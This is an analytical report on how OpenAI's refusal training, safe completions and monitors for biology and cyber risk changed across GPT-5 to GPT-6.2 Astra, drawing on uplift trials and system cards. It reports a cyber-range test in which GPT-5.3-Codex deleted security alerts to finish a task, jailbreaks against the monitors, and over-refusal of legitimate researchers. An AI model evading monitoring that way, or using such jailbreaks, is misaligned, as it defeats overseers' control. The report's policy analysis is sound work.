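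The other problem arises even if the model makes no mistake in any single answer, because the answers can be harmful in combination. *SABER* (2026), a test of AI agents that write and run code, measures how often a series of individually plausible actions results in harm. The rate averaged 21% across models and reached 37.6% for one. A person assembling biological advice would face practical obstacles that a coding agent does not, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for GPT-5 and biology.

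When OpenAI released GPT-5, it considered the risk that users might ask for steadily more detail or combine harmless pieces of information from several sessions. It rated this risk low because novices had not gained much in hour-long quizzes with ChatGPT agent, but those quizzes were too short to support that conclusion.

The safeguards around the model give OpenAI a stronger reply. The monitor checks messages and answers at several points in each turn, and a separate system looks for suspicious accounts, including several accounts run by one person. These safeguards can respond to a pattern that no single answer reveals, so safe-completion training does not have to solve this problem alone, although it and the monitor use the same biological taxonomy.

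### GPT-5's biology rating

OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High in biology from its release. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It wrote that the model remained "on the cusp" of that ability and that the rating was mainly meant to prepare the company for more capable updates.

The scores showed little sign of a jump in capability. OpenAI had added a harder troubleshooting test, for which scientists wrote up 52 laboratory protocols from their own work that were not available online, then described realistic mistakes for the model to diagnose. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest on this test, but only one percentage point above o3. o3 was still the best model on tacit knowledge, and every model still scored below the median expert on the open-ended protocol questions. SecureBio, which also tested versions without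 refusals, found GPT-5 Thinking broadly similar to o3.

OpenAI reused the two biology rules from ChatGPT agent as part of the safeguards that the rating required, and said that safe-completion training made the rules more robust. It did not say that it had developed this training because of the rating.

### Why OpenAI changed its method

Biology results could have influenced the change, but the order of events doesn't suggest that they started it. In December 2024, OpenAI was already describing "safe completion" as an alternative to complying or refusing. Its warnings that its models were close to High began later, in February 2025, and it formally treated ChatGPT agent as High only three weeks before GPT-5 came out. A new training method takes longer than three weeks to develop, so any influence must have come from the earlier warnings. OpenAI has not said when it began work on the new reward.

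OpenAI said it made the change mostly because refusal training is sensitive to how a request is worded and forces a choice between over-refusal and dangerous detail. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor OpenAI, in its public summary, cites a capability score or a Preparedness threshold as the reason.

Yuan and colleagues refer to growing capability in two different senses. When they explain the new policy on illicit behaviour, they say that refusing outright was appropriate for early models such as GPT-4, but that newer reasoning models can handle more nuance. Capability here means skill at following a complicated rule, and it is a reason to let the model answer more. In the biology case study, they mention models' increasing ability to generate and combine technical information, which makes a full answer more dangerous. This second sense is closer to what the Preparedness tests measure, but the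 researchers use it to explain why biology is a good test of the method.

The content of the training is mixed evidence that capability results prompted the change. A reward that penalises actionable detail fits the biology results well, since OpenAI's tests had shown that models were good at troubleshooting and practical know-how, and the new policy lists troubleshooting as one form of harmful help. Biology was also the only subject to get its own case study. But the method covers hate, sexual content and personal data too, where no uplift test had prompted a change. And OpenAI relaxed its rules for many illicit requests, allowing general answers it would previously have refused, whereas a company reacting only to an alarming test result would more likely have tightened them.

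Cybersecurity results explain even less of the change. OpenAI names hacking as a typical dual-use subject, but it rated all the GPT-5 models below High for cyber capability. Pattern Labs, a security firm, tested GPT-5 Thinking and found that it did better than o3 but solved none of four hard challenges. The firm concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

OpenAI would have had enough reason to adopt safe completions without these results. o3's inconsistent refusals were bad for safety and annoyed users, and reasoning models had become good enough to write careful partial answers. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within its policy and more helpful.

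OpenAI originally wrote the biology rules in GPT-5 for ChatGPT agent because it expected its models to reach High capability. Under those rules, whether a dual-use answer was acceptable already depended on how much usable detail it contained. This work may have persuaded OpenAI to apply the same principle everywhere, or at least made the general method more urgent. But the two projects may also have developed in parallel, since both are natural responses to dual-use requests, and OpenAI has published nothing showing which came first.

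## Biology from late 2025 to 2026: uplift trials, later models and refused scientists

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 Thinking High in biology as a precaution. In 2026, several research groups published more direct evidence from controlled trials with novices. By then OpenAI had been training models on its two biology rules for more than six months, so the trials cannot have prompted the rules, though they could have given OpenAI a reason to relax or tighten them.

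### What the trials found

In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It was unclear whether such a model could help a novice carry out an experiment they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial run by the research group Active Site, tested this in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, asked novices to write plans for attacks. In all three, the comparison group had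 the internet but no AI.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 | 139 in the biology part, 527 in all |
| Task | Hands-on laboratory work over eight weeks | Eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, up to 13 hours each | Written attack plans, graded by experts |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3 | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3 | One unreleased model |
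| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Accuracy just over 17% with AI, about 5% without | No material uplift in biology |
| Uncertainty | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | No measure passed the preset tests of size and significance |

The participants in the laboratory trial had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

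The main result Hong and colleagues had chosen was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Only nine of the 153 did. The AI group was more successful at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In a pooled analysis that the researchers had not planned, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

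The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, took the result as some assurance against a large effect. A dramatic benefit looks unlikely, but the data don't rule out a doubling.

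The computer-based trial found a much clearer benefit. AI made novices about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. However, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. For example, on one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%.

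The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's in some respects. Ten participants without a science background did most of the question sets, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without AI. AI made no significant difference on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Part of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from helping participants find the right source.

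Amazon's trial set a demanding standard for uplift. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others wrote one using the internet and revised it with the model the next day. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Experts who reviewed the biology plans rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases, the lowest share among the four kinds of weapon tested.

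### Why laboratory results were weaker

Novices in a laboratory have to ask the right questions and judge the replies. They also need some knowledge that is easier to show than to write down, such as how to keep a culture sterile or what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, but heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

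Poor advice was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on choosing which of the supplied DNA fragments to join, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 went on to complete the DNA task, so clumsy laboratory work had seemed to be the main problem.

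But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, which would make the laboratory step look easier than it is. Still, the finding matters for safety training because models can stop giving wrong advice much faster than people can acquire manual skill. The 2026 models that the researchers tested no longer made several of the consequential mistakes.

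How the trials measured success also contributed to the gap. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 6.4%. If AI raises the chance for each task to 50%, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, to 12.5%. With 75 people in each group, that would mean about five successes without AI and nine with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A test that scores hundreds of separate answers is much more likely to detect the same improvement.

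Trials with novices may also miss the people who benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask sharper questions and check the answers. OpenAI's experts had expected much the same of ChatGPT agent.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, based on raw experimental data, to test for some of what benchmarks leave out. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that real work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which earlier benchmarks built from published figures may miss.

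### Biology training from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

For the first models after GPT-5, OpenAI mostly reported carrying over its earlier safeguards. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, describes the overall safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended its High safeguards to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its Instant models that it treated as High in biology. Instant models answer quickly with little reasoning. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) bases the model's High rating in cybersecurity on its scores at the highest reasoning setting, but gives no specific reason for the biology rating. The model beat the median expert at virology troubleshooting but scored below OpenAI's expert baselines on both open-ended tests of faulty laboratory protocols.

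By then, safety training had made the test of practical know-how harder to interpret, because models sometimes refused its questions or gave only a safe completion. OpenAI therefore reported two scores. GPT-5.5 Instant scored just above the expert baseline of 80% if all refusals and safe completions counted as correct, and below it otherwise.

The biology rules still required the model to refuse help with weaponization and keep its dual-use answers general. OpenAI tested how well three models followed these rules without the system-level monitors, and then with the monitors on for the synthetic prompts.

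| Share of safe answers | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real use, model alone | 99.1% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Easier synthetic prompts, model alone | 97.6% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Harder synthetic prompts, model alone | 89.4% | 81.3% | 48.1% |
| Harder synthetic prompts, model with monitors | 97.4% | 94.9% | 92.3% |

On the harder synthetic prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant answered unsafely more than half the time. GPT-5.5 Thinking also did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI chose these prompts to be among the hardest a model could face, and the results on prompts from real use were much better. Even so, a High rating did not ensure that the training worked as well in the new model as in earlier ones.

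OpenAI responded to the lower scores by rerunning the tests with the monitors on, and did not report any further biology training. The monitors removed about 85% of GPT-5.5 Instant's unsafe answers to the harder prompts. This is a reasonable use of layered safeguards, but it left the model much more dependent on the monitors.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported training changes that were not specific to biology. The company said Astra handled unsafe requests better than the previous model and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. Users flagged as potentially high risk face a stricter refusal boundary, which covers a broader range of dual-use subjects than the boundary for everyone else. Safe completion remained part of the approach, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests of it for users under 18 and for agents.

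Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outside testers at SecureBio found that, with the system-level classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI's rules class such evasion as weaponization, and GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio received the early versions on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

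Further training most likely restored the refusals, though a change to the model's standing instructions could have had the same effect. The fix followed a test of the model's safeguards. SecureBio had found mixed changes in the model's biological capability and no distinct jump.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, Sol, High in biology (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several exploratory additions to the biology tests. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses will be supported by 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it tries to invent methods in computational biology, and in a third, it runs a simulated laboratory. These tests are less about helping a novice than about contributing to expert research or working unaided, which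 are closer to the abilities in the Critical definition.

### Scientists who are refused

Under OpenAI's second biology rule, models withhold detail even from people developing vaccines, so some legitimate researchers will get less help than they need, though it is much harder to say how many. GPT-5 answered nearly all the harmless questions in SecureBio's BioTIER, but GPT-5.5 refused most of the dual-use requests in *RefusalBench*. The two results are compatible if refusals are concentrated in dual-use work. In that case, a botanist might hardly notice them, but they could affect much of a virologist's work.

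*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found the same pattern when seven models had to choose and operate specialised biology software as AI agents. Those available only through their developers' services often declined, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. One of the programs predicts how a virus might change to escape the immune system, which could help someone design a longer-lasting vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

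These refusals do not give a rate of over-refusal, because Lee and colleagues deliberately included some risk in many of the tasks, and a developer might well want its model to decline those tasks. They also counted blocks by external filters together with the models' own refusals, so the results cannot show how many were due to training.

Novices in the computer-based trial had much less trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The figure comes mainly from participants' written comments, and most of the tasks were test questions, which models tend to answer more readily than requests for a protocol. The models also predate GPT-5. Still, safeguards that block working virologists but not novices would hinder legitimate research without preventing novices from misusing the models.

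Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible but wrong answer can deter misuse better than a refusal, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The Active Site participants who joined the wrong DNA fragments show how much time bad advice can waste. But deliberately wrong answers would also waste the time of legitimate scientists, who after a refusal would at least know that they need another source. Researchers who suspected deliberate errors could no longer trust any answer.

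Besides the general case for caution, OpenAI can point to its report that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall, although it did not report this improvement for biology specifically.

### Trusted access for life scientists

In July 2025, OpenAI announced a trusted access programme alongside ChatGPT agent, meant to give vetted users the dual-use detail that the public model withholds. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran asked how OpenAI would vet researchers and balance their needs against security.

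By August 2026 OpenAI also had a specialised model for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind. In *No. 024*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) describes a workbench that OpenAI built around the model inside ChatGPT, with molecule viewers and tools for comparing genetic sequences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the latest version, lists "trust-based access" as a safeguard alongside the model's own behaviour and system-level protections, so vetting supplements the other safeguards. OpenAI tested this version for useful skills, such as medicinal chemistry, as well as hazardous ones.

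Trusted access helps established laboratories more than other users. A university or drug company can vouch for its staff, but a student with poor bacteriophage yields is unlikely to apply for special access to finish a class experiment. Vetting can also fail, since a qualified scientist may have bad intentions or lose control of an account. If most professional biologists get access, OpenAI will face less pressure to relax the rules for the general public.

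### Whether any result loosened the training

The most direct link between an uplift trial and a change in training comes from the radiological weapons part of Amazon's study, in which novices who used the model wrote significantly better plans. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then updated its content moderation and added adversarial examples to the model's core training, aimed at the kinds of help the trial had identified. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

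The trial came before the change, Amazon named it as the reason, and the new training data matched the finding. This is stronger evidence that a trial led to a change in training than OpenAI has published for any of its biology training. It does not show how much the training achieved by itself, because Amazon also changed the moderation system. The same study found no material uplift in biology, and Amazon did not report relaxing anything there.

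OpenAI came closest to loosening its approach in autumn 2025, with the lower risk rating for GPT-5 and the instruction to avoid excessive refusals that the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The reported reason was the needs of health researchers rather than a trial result. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 but did not publish the results until February 2026.

Developers have good reasons not to relax their training after a trial like Active Site's. The models it tested were already out of date when the results appeared, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the findings as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards.

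If every reassuring result is out of date by the time it is published, however, no trial could justify loosening the rules. Developers could avoid this by deciding in advance the largest effect they would accept, then running a larger trial on current models with enough participants to detect any effect above that limit. To set the limit, they would have to judge how uplift in the laboratory translates into real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw Active Site's results and one another's forecasts.

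## August 2025 to mid-2026: rising cyber scores and the first cyber-specific refusal training

OpenAI's biology training changed little in the months after GPT-5, but its models were quickly getting better at hacking. In August 2025 the company rated every GPT-5 model below High in cybersecurity. By February 2026 it was treating a model as High and had begun training its models specifically on how to answer requests about hacking. Much of this work concerned Codex, OpenAI's line of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision.

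### The cyber tests

OpenAI relies mainly on two tests. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the organisers build a program with a deliberate flaw and hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model has to break in and retrieve the text. OpenAI uses public challenges that call for professional skill, and gives the model a computer with common hacking tools. It counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so the score reflects the best a model can do and is a poor measure of its reliability.

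A cyber range is more like a real break-in, because the model gets only a general goal and must attack an emulated network of several machines. The model has to plan the attack, find the weak points and use each machine it takes over to reach the next. In one scenario, it starts with a flawed web application, and must use it to steal valid login details and then change the access rules. The model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

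A third test, CVE-Bench, requires the model to find real flaws in web applications without seeing the code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report on a coding model released that November, explains that the score is the average success rate of single attempts because the test measures consistency. Consistency matters because an attacker who makes frequent mistakes is easier to detect.

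All three tests are easier than an attack on a well-defended company. Capture-the-flag challenges have a planned solution, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range lacks most of the monitoring and clutter of a network in daily use. OpenAI therefore regards strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

### A steep rise in the scores

The table shows the main published results up to GPT-5.5. A dash means that OpenAI gave no comparable number.

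| Model | Release | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber range (15 scenarios) | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% | – | – | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 76% | – | 60% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 67% | 87% | 53% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 78% | 90% | 80% | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 88% | 86% | 73% | High |
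| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 93% | High |

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) highlighted the jump from 27% to 76%. It attributed much of the gain to compaction, which lets a model continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Hacking involves trying many routes and reading long logs, so a model that can keep working finds more vulnerabilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made the same connection and warned of brute-force attacks.

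Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, found no such jump in its outside test. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The newer model solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of six hard ones, whereas GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and one hard. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, which may explain most of the disagreement. If so, the model had improved more at sustaining long tasks than at cyber skills, though that improvement is also useful to an attacker.

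Scores from different publications are also hard to compare. OpenAI kept adding harder scenarios to the cyber range, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score fell from 82% in December to 60% in February. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex its strongest model yet on capture-the-flag. But two months later it published a score of 67% for that model, well below the 76% it had already reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Presumably the test or its settings had changed.

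### Cyber training in models rated below High

OpenAI was training models to refuse some hacking requests well before any of them reached High. It wrote a detailed malware policy for codex-1, an early coding model, and reused the approach for later ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published with GPT-5-Codex in September, describes the process. OpenAI generated varied prompts, code and computer set-ups involving malware, then trained the model to refuse some high-risk requests, give only background or defensive help with others, and handle dual-use cases without refusing too much.

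The model codex-1 refused 98% of the requests in test cases developed by OpenAI's policy experts, and GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused all of them. Once models score 100%, the test can no longer show whether the training is keeping pace with their abilities.

In the September report, OpenAI also said it was investing in cyber safeguards like those it had for biology, to prepare for more capable models. So far it had put in place extra monitoring and security advice for customers. In November the Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High, but recommended harder tests and faster investment in cyber safeguards. In the December post, OpenAI said it was now planning as though each new model could reach High, and listed refusal training among its defences.

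OpenAI introduced broader cyber training with GPT-5.2 the same month. It trained both GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general reasoning model, and GPT-5.2-Codex to be as helpful as possible on security education, but to refuse or "de-escalate" requests for practical help with abuse. De-escalating presumably means steering the user towards something safer. OpenAI's examples of abuse were creating malware, stealing login details and chained exploitation, in which an attacker combines several flaws to get further into a system.

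OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a comparison of three models on difficult cyber prompts.

| Share of answers that were not unsafe | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real use | 86.6% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Synthetic prompts | 93.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, unsafe answers fell from 13.4% to 3.4% on real prompts and from 7% to 0.7% on synthetic ones. OpenAI rated both models below High, so the largest improvement in this comparison came before the first High rating. The models differ in other ways, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also found that the training made GPT-5.2-Codex minimally less helpful on harmless cyber requests and slightly less helpful on high-risk dual-use ones.

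### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was also the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. The rating was a precaution, as it had been for ChatGPT agent in biology. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), said OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

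The cyber range results are the best support for the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. One of the newly passed scenarios required the model to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned, and attack the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

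In another scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this route, and after OpenAI closed it, the model failed the scenario.

Scores on the other two tests changed much less. In the system card, OpenAI found no material difference from GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag, although the launch post shows a gain of ten points. On CVE-Bench the score rose from 87% to 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each). Yet CVE-Bench measures consistency, and OpenAI had said that GPT-5.2-Codex missed the High rating because it was not consistent enough.

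A month later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 86% on CVE-Bench, slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI counted it as meeting every threshold. OpenAI does not give the thresholds alongside the scores, so it is hard to see what separated the two models. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex in simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) and about the same at finding flaws and avoiding detection, but it solved none of the firm's long, multi-stage scenarios.

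In the launch post, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", so the training strengthened some of the model's hacking skills as well as restraining their use. OpenAI's reason was that defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and it had already promoted the previous model for defensive security in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). The reason is a good one, but the capability behind the High rating was probably in part a deliberate result of training.

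### What the model refused and what OpenAI left to monitors

OpenAI focused the safeguards more on sustained campaigns, such as espionage or large-scale disruption, than on one-off scams. It sorted cyber requests into three groups and used these groups for both training and monitoring.

| Group | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the model to do | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
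| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that someone could misuse | Help fully | Little restriction |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated searches for flaws, large-scale scanning, attack tools aimed at hardened systems | Give a safe completion | Monitoring, switching to a weaker model, identity checks for frequent users |
| Harmful actions | Working malware, theft of login details or data, destruction or chained exploitation on other people's systems | Refuse or de-escalate | Monitoring, warnings, suspension or a ban |

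The new model's training largely continued the approach used for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI found that the model followed the cyber policy better than GPT-5.2-Codex did, and that it followed the policy slightly less well than GPT-5.2 Thinking but was more helpful with legitimate requests.

The system card is not entirely clear about the middle group. In one place OpenAI wrote that the model completes dual-use requests, and in another that it gives only a safe completion when the risk is high. Either way, the rules are looser than those for biology. The administrator who asks about a flaw in her login page would probably get a full answer, and so would an intruder who sent the same code. OpenAI argues that this is acceptable because the most serious cyber risks come from whole operations, and a monitor that follows an account over time can detect those better than a model that sees one request.

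The monitor had the same two-stage design as the biology monitor and sorted cyber conversations into the three groups in the table. OpenAI used the results to switch some risky requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and to choose accounts for investigation. Fortune (2026) called the controls unusually tight and reported that OpenAI was also delaying full access for developers, who could have automated the model's use at scale.

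On difficult test cases, the monitor caught 89% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24% of the answers it flagged belonged in the two riskier groups. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past an earlier set-up and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed one for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that anyone who used one would still face detection and action against their account.

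### Trusted access and friction for defenders

Intent is especially hard to judge in security work because defenders practise attacks. For example, a company may hire someone to test whether outsiders can break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model cannot reliably check whose code it is.

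OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, making the decision to allow a request depend partly on who made it. Anyone with an account could use the model's advanced cyber abilities at first, but people who often made high-risk dual-use requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. Verified users could do work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), malware analysis and checks on whether an attack would escape detection. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work.

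Membership did not permit harmful actions, and people who kept asking for help with them could lose access. OpenAI acknowledged that its vetting might still let in a malicious user.

Defenders mainly complain that rules meant to stop attackers also get in the way of their own work. OpenAI admitted that such restrictions had caused friction for good-faith users, and warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while it adjusted its classifiers. They could apply for trusted access or report misclassified requests. The monitor's many false alarms in testing suggest that people doing borderline work did face this problem, although OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases for the test.

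Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, argued that many kinds of authorised vulnerability research should stay open to everyone, provided that people worked on their own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up, and produced something defensive, such as a tested patch. They thought other work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders. OpenAI said it was using this advice to refine the boundary between general and trusted access. The advisers' conditions are reasonable, but a model can enforce the condition on defensive output much more easily than the condition on ownership, because a user can falsely claim to own a system.

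### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the first general-purpose model with High cyber safeguards. OpenAI stopped switching risky requests to a weaker model. Instead, it blocked individual messages for customers who lacked trusted access and whose data it did not retain. For everyone else, it monitored accounts and acted against malicious users afterwards.

A month after the first High rating, the only new element OpenAI reported in its cyber training was a set of methods to discourage unnecessary refusals and excessive caveats. Unsafe answers to the difficult prompts stayed roughly as rare as with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

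OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version, is further evidence that a lower capability rating did not necessarily mean less safety training. OpenAI rated the model below High in both cybersecurity and biology. For biology, it relied mainly on Active Site's laboratory trial, which it called compelling evidence that GPT-5 had never reached High, and on GPT-5.4 mini's scores, which were similar to GPT-5's. It still gave GPT-5.4 mini its full safety training, including the biology part.

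GPT-5.5, released in April, was a larger step in capability. It passed 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios. The UK institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the institute's figure as two in ten, compared with three in ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gave novices and moderately skilled attackers significant uplift in finding and exploiting flaws.

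To check whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had it search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software over several days. It found credible leads, including some that gave it partial control over a program, but never produced a complete working exploit. It was better at searching widely than at deciding which leads to pursue further.

OpenAI made its most specific connection between cyber tests and safeguards with GPT-5.5. It said the test results had led it to focus on two dangers, automated vulnerability research at scale and the chaining of several exploits, and that this focus "informed the design" of the safeguards. But it put the new limits in the monitor, which restricted both kinds of help for users outside the trusted access programme. It again adjusted the training to reduce unnecessary refusals. Chained exploitation was among the examples of what GPT-5.4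 Thinking should refuse but is not among those for GPT-5.5, although neither list is complete.

The monitor was not a secure replacement. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

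OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and treated all of them as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The added safeguards include classifiers that check the model's output as it is written and can stop an unsafe answer partway. Without the full set of safeguards, Sol performed much like GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so the main reported gain was in the protections around the model.

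The tenfold figure counts blocked activity, not prevented harm. A stricter setting would raise it even if it stopped no more attackers. OpenAI acknowledged the friction for harmless users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is a practical compromise for simple questions but less useful to a defender who needs the stronger model.

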